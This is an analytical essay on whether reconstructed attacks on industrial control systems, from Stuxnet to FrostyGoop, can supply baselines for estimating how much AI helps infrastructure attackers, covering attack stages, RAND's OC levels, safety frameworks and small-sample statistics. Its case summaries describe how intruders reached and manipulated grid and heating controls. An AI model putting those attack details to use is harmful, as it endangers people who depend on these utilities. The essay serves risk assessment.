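# Can past attacks on industrial systems calibrate estimates of AI uplift to infrastructure attackers?

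## What an estimate of AI uplift needs from a baseline

AI uplift is the change that access to artificial intelligence makes to an attacker's cost, time, required skill, chance of success or number of attempts, all else equal. AI companies and governments want to know how large it is for attacks on infrastructure such as power grids and water plants, because it affects which models a company should release and with what safeguards. Estimating uplift means comparing what an attack takes with AI to a baseline, which is what the same attack would take without AI. Investigators have publicly reconstructed a handful of attacks with physical effects, from Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, to FrostyGoop, malware behind a heating outage in the Ukrainian city of Lviv in 2024. These cases are the obvious place to look for a baseline for such attacks,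 but it is less clear how useful they are for estimating one.

### The machinery and the stages of an attack

Power grids, pipelines and waterworks depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Office computers used for email and billing are information technology (IT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, explains OT through the control loop. A sensor measures something physical, a controller compares the measurement with a target called a set point, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor makes the correction.

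A water pumping station is a small-scale example of all this. A pump might fill a tank on a hill, with a gauge in the tank sending the water level to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer in the pump house. The PLC starts the pump when the level drops too low and stops it when the tank is nearly full. The gauge, PLC and pump controls together form an industrial control system (ICS), meaning the OT that runs an industrial process. The water company may own dozens of stations, too many to staff, so operators watch them from a control room through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. It lets them see every tank level, change a set point or start a pump many kilometres away.

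An intruder who reached those screens could stop the pump. If the tank holds a day's water, that might achieve nothing, because the operators would have a day to notice and send someone with a key. To cause a lasting shortage or break equipment, the intruder would need process knowledge, which means understanding the physical plant well enough to know which commands would do harm.

This need shapes the whole sequence of an attack. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides that sequence into two stages. The first resembles ordinary espionage. The attacker researches the company, enters the office network (with a malicious email, say, or a stolen remote-access password), secures a way to return, and looks for a path across to OT. The attacker also does much of the learning about the plant in this stage, since that information is often held on office machines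 or by a supplier. In the second stage, which sets industrial attacks apart, the attacker builds a means of producing the intended effect in that particular plant, tests it on similar or identical equipment, and only then delivers and uses it.

Building and testing mostly take place away from the victim's network, using stolen data, so they will not appear in the victim's logs. Assante and Lee warn that building and testing can put a long gap between the intrusion and the attack. Some attackers can also skip parts of the sequence. Control equipment connected directly to the internet lets an intruder skip most of the first half, and disrupting a control system is much easier than manipulating a process in a planned way. The time it takes to attack a water plant therefore has no single value, with or without AI.

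### Uplift as a comparison with a counterfactual

Estimating AI uplift requires a counterfactual in which only access to AI changes, while the attacker, the target and the date stay the same. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) first estimates the risk from attackers who make negligible or no use of AI, then estimates what AI adds. The date matters because an attacker working without AI in 2026 still has a decade of published research and leaked tools that an attacker in 2015 lacked, so a duration taken from a 2015 case is a baseline only for 2015.

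Write B for the baseline and A for the same quantity with AI. Uplift as a ratio is B/A, and as a difference it is B − A. (For quantities that AI pushes up, such as the chance of success, the order flips.)

Suppose AI cuts one task from 24 months to 12 and another from 2 days to 1. The ratio is 2 in both cases, but saving 12 months affects risk far more than saving 1 day. If defenders have a steady 5 per cent chance each month of discovering an intruder, an operation that must stay hidden for 24 months goes undiscovered with probability 0.95^24, or about 29 per cent. Cutting it to 12 months raises that probability to 54 per cent, while cutting an operation from 2 days to 1 raises it only from 99.7 to 99.8 per cent. The 12-month saving also allows a group that can pay its people for only 18 months to finish the task with six months to spare, whereas needing one extra day rarely stops an attacker.

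Repetition can reverse the ranking. A criminal group that performs the two-day task all year gets through about 180 targets, or 365 if each takes one day. So neither the ratio nor the difference is enough to rank the improvements without knowing how often the attacker performs the task and what limits the operation. The ratio also fails when the baseline chance of success is zero, because any increase from zero is infinite in relative terms. A novice attacking a power grid is roughly in this position.

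An error in the baseline causes a proportional error in the uplift estimate. If an AI-assisted attack takes 3 months, the uplift is eightfold if the same attack would take 24 months without AI, twofold if it would take 6, and nil if it would take 3. An analyst who measured the AI-assisted attack perfectly but didn't know the baseline couldn't tell which of these is right.

### What AI might change besides time

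Uplift can be measured in units other than months. An attack also requires some amount of money, labour and skill, has some probability of success, and is feasible for some number of people. AI can change any of these without changing the others much.

AI can reduce the labour an operation takes without shortening it. Ten people working for six months put in 60 person-months. If AI takes over half their work, labour falls to 30 person-months, but the operation may still last six months if the team spends most of that time waiting for access or test equipment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises companies to look for the bottlenecks in offensive operations where AI could help. That seems right, since speeding up a step that takes a tenth of the time can save at most a tenth of the total.

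The cost of a past attack can mean either the full cost of developing the capability or the added cost of one more attack. RAND, the American research institute, observed in a 2024 study on protecting AI models from theft that a state with tools and infrastructure already in place pays far less for one more attack than the full cost. A newcomer faces the full cost, so an analyst who uses the state's added cost as the newcomer's baseline will set it too low and underestimate how much AI helps the newcomer.

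The skill an attack requires and its chance of success can also change separately. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in an older brief that using machine learning to model an industrial process would reduce failed attacks by advanced actors but would not improve the operations of less sophisticated ones. On that view, AI makes existing attackers more reliable without adding to their number. A language model that explains equipment and writes code might instead lower the skill an attack requires, so that more people could try. This would matter a good deal even if each of them were unlikely to succeed. With a 1 per cent chance per attempt, 100 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

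### The OC1 to OC5 scale

RAND's study also introduced the operational capacity levels OC1 to OC5 as shorthand for attackers' resources. The levels classify operations, so the same hacker group can run one operation at OC2 and a more serious one at OC3. RAND repeated the definitions in a later report on protecting AI companies' research secrets.

| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Existing resources |
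|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
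| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

OC3 also takes in insiders, who have much less money and expertise but already have access to the organisation.

An analyst can use this scale to express uplift as a shift between levels, for instance that AI lets an OC2 operation achieve what used to take OC3. This is convenient, but it assumes that money, people, time and infrastructure rise together. RAND acknowledges that it has simplified several factors into one scale, and AI may well raise some of them without the others. A model might give one person the programming capacity of a team without providing any infrastructure or legal cover. The scale also comes from work on data theft. RAND's examples of expertise at the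 upper levels are cybersecurity, human intelligence gathering and physical operations, and don't include knowledge of how a substation or a treatment plant works.

### Why AI developers' safety frameworks depend on it

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities require which precautions. Several of these policies depend on uplift, and they tend to describe the amount with an adjective. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale. Google defines the baseline in a footnote as one without generative AI, but does not quantify "sufficient".

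When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers what other publicly available models can already do, and how frequent and severe related events have been in the past. The same model could give a large uplift compared with no AI and almost none compared with its competitors, so it is worth asking which baseline any uplift claim uses.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber offence risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, but does not quantify "significantly". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that the company's Astra model had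 become the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained this in terms of the model's capabilities, saying that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing it at every stage. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

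A capability threshold like this can be applied without a baseline, because it depends only on whether the model finds and exploits the flaws. But estimating how much more danger a water company is in requires one. Some attackers could find and exploit unknown flaws before Astra existed, and the added danger depends on how many of them there were and what resources they needed.

Vague thresholds also create a legal problem, because a violation of "sufficient uplift" seems hard to prove. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to supply safety frameworks, and that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for companies that violate their own. They graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk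 it would tolerate.

Murray and colleagues argue for numerical predictions because they can turn out wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and yearly damages do not change, people can find the mistake, whereas a prediction that damages will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This argument is persuasive, but a tenfold rise has to be measured from a baseline. If the baseline is a guess, the number mostly adds an appearance of precision.

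### Whether the historical cases can supply it

One reason to use past attacks as a baseline is that they are the best public evidence of people carrying an attack from first intrusion to physical effect, against real operators and in plants with their own quirks. Most of them predate capable language models, so they show what attackers did without AI assistance. The alternative is to ask experts, as Murray and colleagues do because historical data are so scarce. But experts on industrial attacks presumably draw on many of the same cases, and using the cases directly at least lets readers check the reasoning. A rough answer may also be enough for some purposes. Judging whether a certain kind of attack took the resources of OC3 or OC5 does not require knowing whether it lasted 18 months or 24.

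The case against using past attacks as a baseline is that the known cases are few, oddly selected and old. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public, so the known cases are a poor sample. Records of those cases also have gaps. Assante and Lee remark that industrial operators have historically had little visibility into their own networks and sparse forensic evidence after a compromise. The surviving records show the resources the attackers used, which may be far more than the effect required, since a state with ample staff and no deadline has little reason to be efficient. Targets and tools have also changed since then. A two-year baseline taken from such a case might be much too long for an efficient attacker today and too short for one who lacks a state's accumulated tools, and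 an analyst cannot tell from the case itself how far off it is in either direction.

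## What the reconstructed attacks record about time, people, skill and cost

An analyst can arrange the historical cases in a small dataset, with a start date, an end date and a physical result for each attack. Each value needs a label, because investigators had to estimate many of them and several that matter for uplift are missing. A value is observed if a log or recovered file shows it or a witness reported it, inferred if analysts worked it out from other evidence, and unknown if the published accounts discussed here do not give it.

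### The cases

The oldest case is fast16, a sabotage tool first described publicly in SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026). Its components carry build dates from June to August 2005. The tool spread through a Windows network and falsified the results of engineering simulations, without touching any machinery. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) identified two of the simulation programs and concluded that the attackers were targeting nuclear weapons research. This makes fast16 a borderline example of an attack on an industrial system, but its makers needed the same kind of process knowledge as someone attacking a plant.

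Stuxnet attacked the PLCs that controlled uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) traced about 12,000 infections to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The earliest of the ten dates from 23 June 2009. When Stuxnet reached a suitable computer, it changed the code on the PLCs and hid the change from anyone who checked. One version destroyed centrifuges by changing how fast they spun, according to *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, CSET, 2020).

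On 23 December 2015, intruders cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They had used malicious email attachments to enter the office networks, where they stole passwords, and then reached the control software by remote access. E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, investigated with the training institute SANS. Its *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) attributes the outage to people operating the companies' own controls, with malware used only to gain access and slow the recovery. The attackers also corrupted communication devices at substations, so that operators could not restore power remotely, and jammed a call centre with thousands of phone calls. A US government alert, ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), puts the attacks on the three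 companies within 30 minutes of each other. The outages lasted up to six hours, according to *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2016).

A year later, on 17 December 2016, malware known as Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE did the switching at a substation in Kyiv and blacked out part of the city. The antivirus company ESET, which analysed the malware first, thought it was "most probably involved" in the outage, whereas the industrial security company Dragos reported in *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017) that it had confirmed the link. *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018) gives the most detailed timeline, based on logs and forensic data that had not been available earlier.

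The next three cases are documented in much less detail. TRITON struck an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017 and targeted the safety system, which shuts a process down when conditions become dangerous. A coding error triggered that shutdown, and Cary and Cebul believe the attackers could otherwise have caused physical damage. In April 2022, Ukrainian operators discovered Industroyer2, a narrower successor to the 2016 malware. In *A Tale of Two Industroyers*, Salazar, Castro and colleagues describe the original as the only malware known to have caused a blackout, so Industroyer2 evidently failed to cause one. Researchers discovered the PIPEDREAM toolkit, also called INCONTROLLER, in 2022. In *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024) mention that one of its components surveys industrial equipment, but they name no victim.

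Intruders attacked a heating company in Lviv on the night of 22 January 2024. They made its controllers report false measurements, which caused the system to run incorrectly. More than 600 apartment buildings lost their heating in sub-zero weather, and repairs took almost two days.

In the table, O stands for observed, I for inferred and U for unknown.

| Case | First known access | Date of effect | Development time | Team | Skill and equipment | Physical result | Worked as intended? |
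|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | U | U | Components built June–August 2005 (O); upkeep over years (I) | U | Knowledge of nuclear weapons simulation (I) | Probable delay to weapons research (I) | U |
| Stuxnet | June 2009 at organisations linked to Iran (O); earlier version active from 2007 (I) | U | Six months for the later version (I) | Five to ten core developers (I) | Four unpatched Windows flaws and two compromised certificates (O); replica of the plant's controls (I) | Damage to centrifuges (I) | Probably (I), though it spread far beyond its targets (O) |
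| Ukraine 2015 | More than six months before, perhaps March 2015 (I) | 23 December 2015 (O) | U | Several operators (O); total U | Custom firmware (O); practice on three control systems and test equipment (I) | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours (O) | Yes (I) |
| Ukraine 2016, Industroyer | Between January and October 2016 (I) | 17 December 2016 (O) | U | U | Ordinary intrusion tools and malware for four grid protocols (O) | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour (O) | Blackout yes (O); probable attempt at equipment damage no (I) |
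| TRITON | U | 2017 (O) | U | U | Malware for one type of safety controller (O) | Short shutdown without lasting damage (O) | No, because of a coding error (I) |
| Industroyer2 | U | No blackout; discovery on 8 April 2022 (O) | U | U | Malware for one grid protocol (O) | No blackout (O) | No (I) |
| PIPEDREAM | U | U; discovery in 2022 (O) | U | U | Ability to survey industrial equipment (O) | U | U |
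| FrostyGoop | 17 April 2023 (I) | 22–23 January 2024 (O) | U; a sample existed by 30 October 2023 (O) | U | Short program using a public code library (O) | More than 600 buildings without heating for almost two days (O) | Yes (I) |

The table has no column for money because the amount spent is unknown in all eight cases. Some of the other gaps, particularly for TRITON, Industroyer2 and PIPEDREAM, are there because the information comes from brief secondhand accounts, and fuller investigations may fill them.

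The observed entries mostly describe the end of an attack, when power or heating failed and many people noticed. Even these entries are imprecise. ESET puts the 2016 outage at an hour, while Cary and Cebul put it at several hours. For 2015, E-ISAC lists 30 disconnected substations at one company, then gives a total of at least 27 across all three companies and adds that the true number is probably higher. These discrepancies hardly affect an uplift estimate, but uncertainty about the preparation does, because the two quantities most needed for a baseline, development time and team size, are inferred or unknown for almost every attack.

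### How long an attack took

The 2016 attack has the best timeline, but how long it took depends on which event counts as the start. Slowik thought the attackers might have got in through a phishing campaign as early as January 2016, and was confident that they were established in the office network by October. On 1 December they created accounts on a machine connected to the control network. Activity then slowed until 12 December, when they began surveying the network and testing a password on more than 100 machines. They copied the malware across on about 16 December, and it took effect the next day.

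The attack took eleven months, two months, sixteen days or five days, depending on the starting point. Each figure is a reasonable baseline for some purpose. The longest covers a whole campaign against a chosen target, and the shortest covers what a prepared team did once it was familiar with the target's systems.

None of them includes writing Industroyer, for which there is no start date. Preparation may also have begun before the 2016 intrusion, since Cary and Cebul report that two of the malware's modules relied on information from the 2015 attack. If so, some of the work for the 2016 attack was done during the 2015 one, and a newcomer wanting to repeat the 2016 operation would have to do the work of both.

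The other well-documented intrusions were also long. E-ISAC put first access in the 2015 case more than six months before the outage, and dated the start of the operation to March, nine months before the outage. In the FrostyGoop case, the attackers may have gained access on 17 April 2023, and the attack took effect 280 days later. Attackers seem to have prepared for months in all three cases. But all three took place in Ukraine, and investigators have linked each to Russian attackers, so they are weak evidence about how long anyone else would need.

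Attackers can also spend a long time in a network without doing much work. In the FrostyGoop timeline from Graham and colleagues, the intruders exploited a router on 17 April, and on 20 and 26 April they installed a tool for getting back in. The next dated action inside the network came seven months later, on 30 November, when they stole passwords. They stole passwords again on 14 December and attacked on 22 January. The published dates are consistent with one person working only on those six days, which is about a week of work, or with five people working full time throughout, which is about 45 person-months. The attackers might have spent the gap studying the heating system, working on other victims, or waiting for winter, when losing heat does the most harm. If they were waiting for winter, AI would not have saved them any time.

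The starting date is uncertain. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could not confirm that the attackers came in through the router, and thought they might have used control equipment exposed to the internet. In that case, the attack may not have begun with the April break-in.

The evidence about when the malware was ready is slightly better. *Cold Reality* (O'Meara, Ahlers and Pahl, 2024) notes that someone uploaded FrostyGoop to a public malware repository on 30 October 2023, twelve weeks before the heating failed. A working sample therefore existed by that date, but the date doesn't show how long it took to write.

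### How many people, and at what cost

The table contains one estimate of a development team. In a section of its dossier that it introduced as "only speculation", based on the technical features of the code, Symantec wrote that Stuxnet's full cycle "may have taken six months and five to ten core developers". A risk model could easily use this estimate, since it converts to 30 to 60 person-months of labour. But while experienced programmers can judge from a finished program roughly what it would take to write, they can't see how long its developers really took or what they tried and threw away.

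The estimate also leaves out much of the operation. Symantec said elsewhere that the estimate excluded quality assurance and management. The attackers needed the plant's design documents, which an insider or earlier malware may have stolen, and a replica of its control equipment for testing. They compromised the digital certificates of two companies, perhaps by physically entering their premises, and may have relied on a contractor or an insider to carry the malware into the plant. Cary and Cebul write that the attackers reportedly tested Stuxnet on many of the machines used in enrichment.

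Taken literally, Symantec's figure would place Stuxnet at OC3 on RAND's scale, the level of a cybercrime syndicate. At an assumed $15,000 per person-month, the labour comes to between $450,000 and $900,000. Together with the team size and the duration, that fits OC3 almost exactly. Few people would accept this as a description of Stuxnet, because the figure excludes so much.

Six months now looks too short even for the programming, because Symantec later found an older version, Stuxnet 0.5, that had been in operation between 2007 and 2009, with signs of activity as early as 2005. The original estimate could still be about right for the version that appeared in June 2009, but four years is a better guess for the whole project. Using four years instead of six months as the baseline would change any uplift ratio by a factor of eight.

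Estimates for the other cases are vaguer. Staff at the Ukrainian companies told ICS-CERT's team that "multiple external humans" operated the breakers in 2015. Their account implies at least two operators, not counting whoever wrote the firmware or made the phone calls, but the team relied on interviews and could not independently review the technical evidence. Slowik thought that the group behind the 2016 attack might previously have been the industrial development team for the group behind the 2015 attack. If he was right, it would be difficult to separate the labour that went into each attack.

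For fast16, analysts could only describe the kind of organisation involved. SentinelLABS inferred a "well-resourced, long-running development program", partly because the code contained traces of old version-control habits associated with government and military work. Symantec reached a similar view from the tool's tailored modifications for up to ten builds of the simulation software, which suggest that its makers followed the victims' updates for years. They also seem to have added support for an older build after a newer one. Symantec tentatively suggests that a user noticed odd results and went back to the old software, so the attackers adapted the tool to it. If something like this happened, much of the labour went into maintenance, which would not be counted in an estimate of initial development time.

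Nobody can calculate the labour cost of these attacks because there is no headcount or record of hours, and labour may not have been the largest expense. Replica equipment, stolen documents and people with access to a plant also cost money, but the public accounts don't include prices for any of them. Any dollar figure for one of these attacks therefore comes from multiplying an assumed wage by a guessed amount of labour.

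### Which skills were scarce

Getting into the victims' networks mostly took ordinary skills. Slowik wrote that even a junior penetration tester, someone learning to break into networks with the owner's permission, would recognise the methods used in 2016. The attackers stole passwords with a publicly available program, which they barely disguised, and ran an administration tool that was two years out of date. In the 2015 case, E-ISAC saw no exploit code, because the attackers tricked employees into enabling a Microsoft Office feature and then logged in with real credentials. Stuxnet is the exception. It needed four expensive, unpatched Windows flaws, partly because the computers that programmed the PLCs were unlikely to be online.

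Knowledge of the particular site was harder to get. The three Ukrainian companies used different control systems, and the intruders had to learn all of them well enough to attack the companies at nearly the same time. E-ISAC judged that the attackers' strongest capability was their long reconnaissance and coordination, ahead of their tools or technical expertise. It had high confidence that they had tested their methods beforehand, and thought they probably had their own equipment to test on.

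Such knowledge transfers poorly. Cary and Cebul point out that a company making the same product in two factories may control them quite differently. The safety device that TRITON targeted was in use at 18,000 other locations, but the attackers would have had to modify the malware for it to work at any of them.

Attackers can partly make up for missing knowledge with software. Industroyer had two modules that searched for equipment and guessed device names, and it could use four industrial protocols, the standards control equipment follows to exchange commands. Salazar and colleagues explain that this allowed it to operate from a central control room or from inside a substation. Industroyer2 could use only one protocol. The attackers may have known by then what equipment they would find, or they may have been in a hurry, and the two explanations would imply very different amounts of preparation.

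Two recent incidents suggest that plant knowledge can matter more than software. *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (Help Net Security, 2026) takes both from a quarterly review by the security company Kaspersky. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder forced valves in the refrigeration system open, and liquid carbon dioxide destroyed the compressors. Malware called ZionSiphon, aimed at Israeli water plants, had many of the components of an industrial weapon, but the function that was supposed to change the chlorine level and water flow did neither. The article concludes that domain knowledge explains the difference. That is plausible, but the damage doesn't establish what the intruder understood, because someone forcing valves open more or less at random could also have wrecked the compressors.

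The distinction matters for uplift because the attackers in these cases already had the common skills. A model that only helped them break into office networks would have removed a fairly small obstacle, whereas one that could interpret stolen plant documents might have shortened the reconnaissance. Both would help a novice, who has neither kind of skill.

### How often something went wrong

Well-resourced attackers made basic mistakes. The 2016 attackers had a tool meant to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect grid equipment before a fault can damage it. The programmer had reversed the parts of each address, so the tool sent its traffic to the wrong addresses, and Slowik called it "effectively useless". A coding error in TRITON exposed an operation that might otherwise have continued. Cary and Cebul also describe Havex, an espionage tool that was reportedly discovered in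 2014 after it accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown at an industrial plant. ZionSiphon deleted itself because of a mistake in the code that checked whether it had reached the right target.

Stuxnet was much better made, and Symantec remarked that it was mostly free of bugs, which is rare for malware. Yet by September 2010 it had reached about 100,000 computers, most of them of no use to the attackers. Symantec thought the attackers may have accepted this spread as necessary to reach machines that were not on a network, so it is hard to say whether to count the spread as an error.

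The relay tool changes how the 2016 case should be interpreted. In a later reassessment, Dragos argued that the blackout was a preliminary step, and that the attackers wanted to leave the grid without protection so that equipment might suffer physical damage. SecurityWeek reported Slowik's view that they had also hoped for much wider outages. On that reading, the attackers may have had access for a year and had purpose-built malware, but they failed to cause the destruction they intended and caused only an hour-long blackout. An analyst who records the case as a successful blackout would get a baseline for a less ambitious attack than the one the group attempted, and might well overstate what the blackout alone required.

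AI might have prevented some of these errors. A careful reviewer would catch a reversed address in minutes, and a language model might have caught it too. Fixing it would have raised the operation's chance of doing lasting damage. Nobody can say by how much, because the working tool would still have had to affect the relays as planned, and the rest of the plan would have had to succeed.

### Two attacks with little in common

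The durations recorded for Stuxnet and FrostyGoop aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. Symantec gave six months for developing Stuxnet, while FrostyGoop's nine months run from possible access to effect. Comparing the two numbers would wrongly suggest that FrostyGoop, an attack on heating, was the bigger job.

Stuxnet had to enter a facility whose key computers were probably not connected to the internet, find one specific arrangement of equipment, and damage it while operators saw nothing wrong. Since its developers could not count on controlling it from outside, they had to program every decision in advance. The attack required unpatched software flaws, certificates, replica equipment and detailed knowledge of how the centrifuges ran.

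CyberScoop's *Simple ‘FrostyGoop’ malware responsible for turning off Ukrainians’ heat in January attack* rightly calls the malware simple. FrostyGoop sends ordinary commands in Modbus, an open protocol from 1979 that equipment in nearly every industry supports. Its developers took the code for this from a public code library. At the Lviv company, the router, servers and heating controllers were not properly separated, so the intruders could send commands straight to the controllers. They also replaced the controllers' software with an older version that lacked the company's monitoring features. According to Graham and colleagues, the intruders did not try to destroy the equipment.

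FrostyGoop was a simpler attack than Stuxnet but may have directly affected more people. It left the residents of hundreds of buildings without heating in January, while Stuxnet damaged machines in a closed facility. The effort behind an attack and the harm it causes are not correlated closely enough for an analyst to estimate one from the other.

Someone who wanted to repeat the Lviv attack on a similarly exposed system would need a short program and enough understanding of the controllers to know which values to change, and a capable model could plausibly help with both. Repeating Stuxnet would still require a replica of the target and a way into a closed facility, however quickly a model wrote the code. The Lviv attack is therefore the better comparison for a water company whose pump controllers are reachable from the internet. A baseline taken from Stuxnet would make the company look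 far safer than it is.

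## How much a small and selected set of cases can show

An analyst who uses FrostyGoop rather than Stuxnet as the comparison for an exposed water company is still relying on a single case. Pooling all eight cases gives a small sample, and standard statistical methods can estimate how much a sample of that size would show if it had no other flaws. The calculations below use round numbers as illustrations and do not estimate real attack rates. The first two also overstate how much the cases can show, because they treat the known cases as a fair sample of all attacks.

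### How often attacks happen

Suppose eight attacks came to light in 15 years. If the same 15 years could be rerun many times with the same attackers and defences, the count would vary by luck. The Poisson distribution describes this variation for events that occur independently at a steady average rate. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives a formula for the range of averages compatible with an observed count, and Zielinski (2021) credits the method to Garwood, who published it in 1936. It uses the chi-square distribution, which statisticians can look up in tables. For eight events, the 95 per cent interval is:

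- lower limit: half the 2.5th percentile of chi-square with 16 degrees of freedom, or 6.91 / 2 ≈ 3.5
- upper limit: half the 97.5th percentile of chi-square with 18 degrees of freedom, or 31.53 / 2 ≈ 15.8

If the true average were 3.5 attacks, eight or more would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were 15.8, eight or fewer would be equally rare. The underlying rate could therefore be anything from one attack every four years to slightly more than one a year.

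This makes it hard to detect an effect of AI in the counts. If the next 15 years brought 16 attacks, twice as many as before, the increase could easily be due to chance. There would have to be at least 20 attacks for the increase to be statistically significant in a standard test at the 5 per cent level. Over only two years, when the old rate would produce about one attack, there would have to be five.

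Larger counts have the same problem to a lesser degree. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counts 57 publicly known cyberattacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Its definition is broad and includes ransomware that stops a factory by disabling its office computers. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would still produce a gap this large about 12 per cent of the time. In *number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, Peterson (2026) considers the number largely unchanged since 2022, which seems the safer reading. In *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, Ginter writes that the fall cannot be definitively explained.

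The interval for the eight cases is probably too narrow, because the attacks were not independent. Russia may be behind several of them, so a single government's decision could add or remove several events at once. The number of cases also depends on what counts as an event, and an analyst who includes only attacks with physical effects starts with fewer than eight.

### How long a campaign takes

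Durations are easier to compare as ratios than as differences, so an analyst would normally take their logarithms first. Suppose we knew the lengths of seven campaigns and their standard deviation was 1 on the natural-log scale, so that roughly two-thirds of campaigns last between 1/2.7 and 2.7 times the typical length. The seven real lengths are not available, but a spread like this is plausible for attacks as different as Stuxnet and FrostyGoop.

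With seven observations, the multiplier for a 95 per cent interval is 2.447. It is larger than the familiar 1.96 because the analyst has to estimate the spread from the same seven campaigns. Two calculations follow from it:

- typical length: 2.447 × 1/√7 ≈ 0.92, and e^0.92 ≈ 2.5
- length of one new campaign: 2.447 × √(1 + 1/7) ≈ 2.62, and e^2.62 ≈ 14

So the analyst knows the typical length of a campaign only to within a factor of 2.5 in either direction. If the estimate is eight months, the true figure could be anywhere from about three to 20 months. A single new campaign could be 14 times shorter or longer than the estimate without being unusual, so it could last anywhere from 18 days to nine years.

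Even if AI made a typical attacker eight times faster, an attack that would have taken eight months would take one, which is still within the range of ordinary campaigns without AI. An attack would have to take less than 18 days to stand out. Even then, the attackers might have been fast because they chose an easy target or already knew the equipment.

Comparing only similar attacks can reduce the variation between cases, but it also makes the sample smaller. Suppose an analyst keeps three closely matched cases and the standard deviation falls by half, to 0.5. With only three observations, the multiplier rises to 4.303, and a new campaign would still have to be 12 times shorter to stand out, so discarding the other four cases gains almost nothing.

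More AI-assisted cases would make smaller differences in campaign length detectable. Seven AI-assisted campaigns would have to be about a third as long, on average, as the seven older ones to differ clearly from them. But an analyst would need more than 30 campaigns of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a halving of campaign length, and governments and companies have publicly reconstructed far fewer industrial attacks than that.

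### The attempts nobody counted

Estimating how likely an attack is to succeed requires knowing the number of attempts, including those that failed or went undetected. Suppose the record contains eight successes. The table shows the success rate if attackers had made 16 attempts and if they had made 80.

| | 16 attempts | 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 10% |
| 95% interval for the rate | 25% to 75% | 4% to 19% |
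| Largest possible increase from AI | 2 times | 10 times |
| Extra successes if every attempt succeeded | 8 | 72 |

The intervals come from an exact method of the kind Agresti and Min (2001) recommend for small samples when an analyst does not want to rely on large-sample approximations. But the difference between the columns matters more than the width of either interval. With 16 attempts, attackers already succeed half the time, so AI can at most double their success rate. With 80, it could multiply the rate by ten. An analyst with a record of only the eight successes cannot tell which situation applies.

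The number of attempts matters just as much when there are no successes. Investigators have not attributed any of the eight cases to a novice working alone. If novices made ten serious attempts and all failed, their true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent (the highest rate at which ten failures in a row would happen at least one time in 20). If they made 300 attempts and all failed, the limit falls to 1 per cent. If they never tried, the absence of successes is no evidence of whether they could succeed, with or without AI.

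Political scientists face a similar problem with wars and coups. *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations* (King and Zeng, 2001) recommends collecting all the events and a small sample of non-events when non-events outnumber events by dozens or thousands to one. This saves most of the labour. Researchers can do this for wars because they can list pairs of countries that stayed at peace, but nobody has a list of failed attacks on power grids to sample from.

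Researchers can sometimes estimate how many events are missing from their records. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking, say, 50, returning them and making a second catch. If 10 of the 40 fish in the second catch have marks, the lake probably holds about 200. Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, applied this method, called capture-recapture, to Dutch companies. They matched victims across police reports, one incident response company's cases, and websites where criminals publish stolen data. They estimated that large and medium-sized companies suffered about 356 attacks from 2019 to 2022, of which only 145, or 41 per cent, appeared in any of the three sources.

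Even with hundreds of cases, the estimated number of missing attacks depended on the statistical model. When Meurs and colleagues allowed for one more connection between the lists, their estimate for large companies rose from 81 to 169. They judged their estimate for small companies unreliable.

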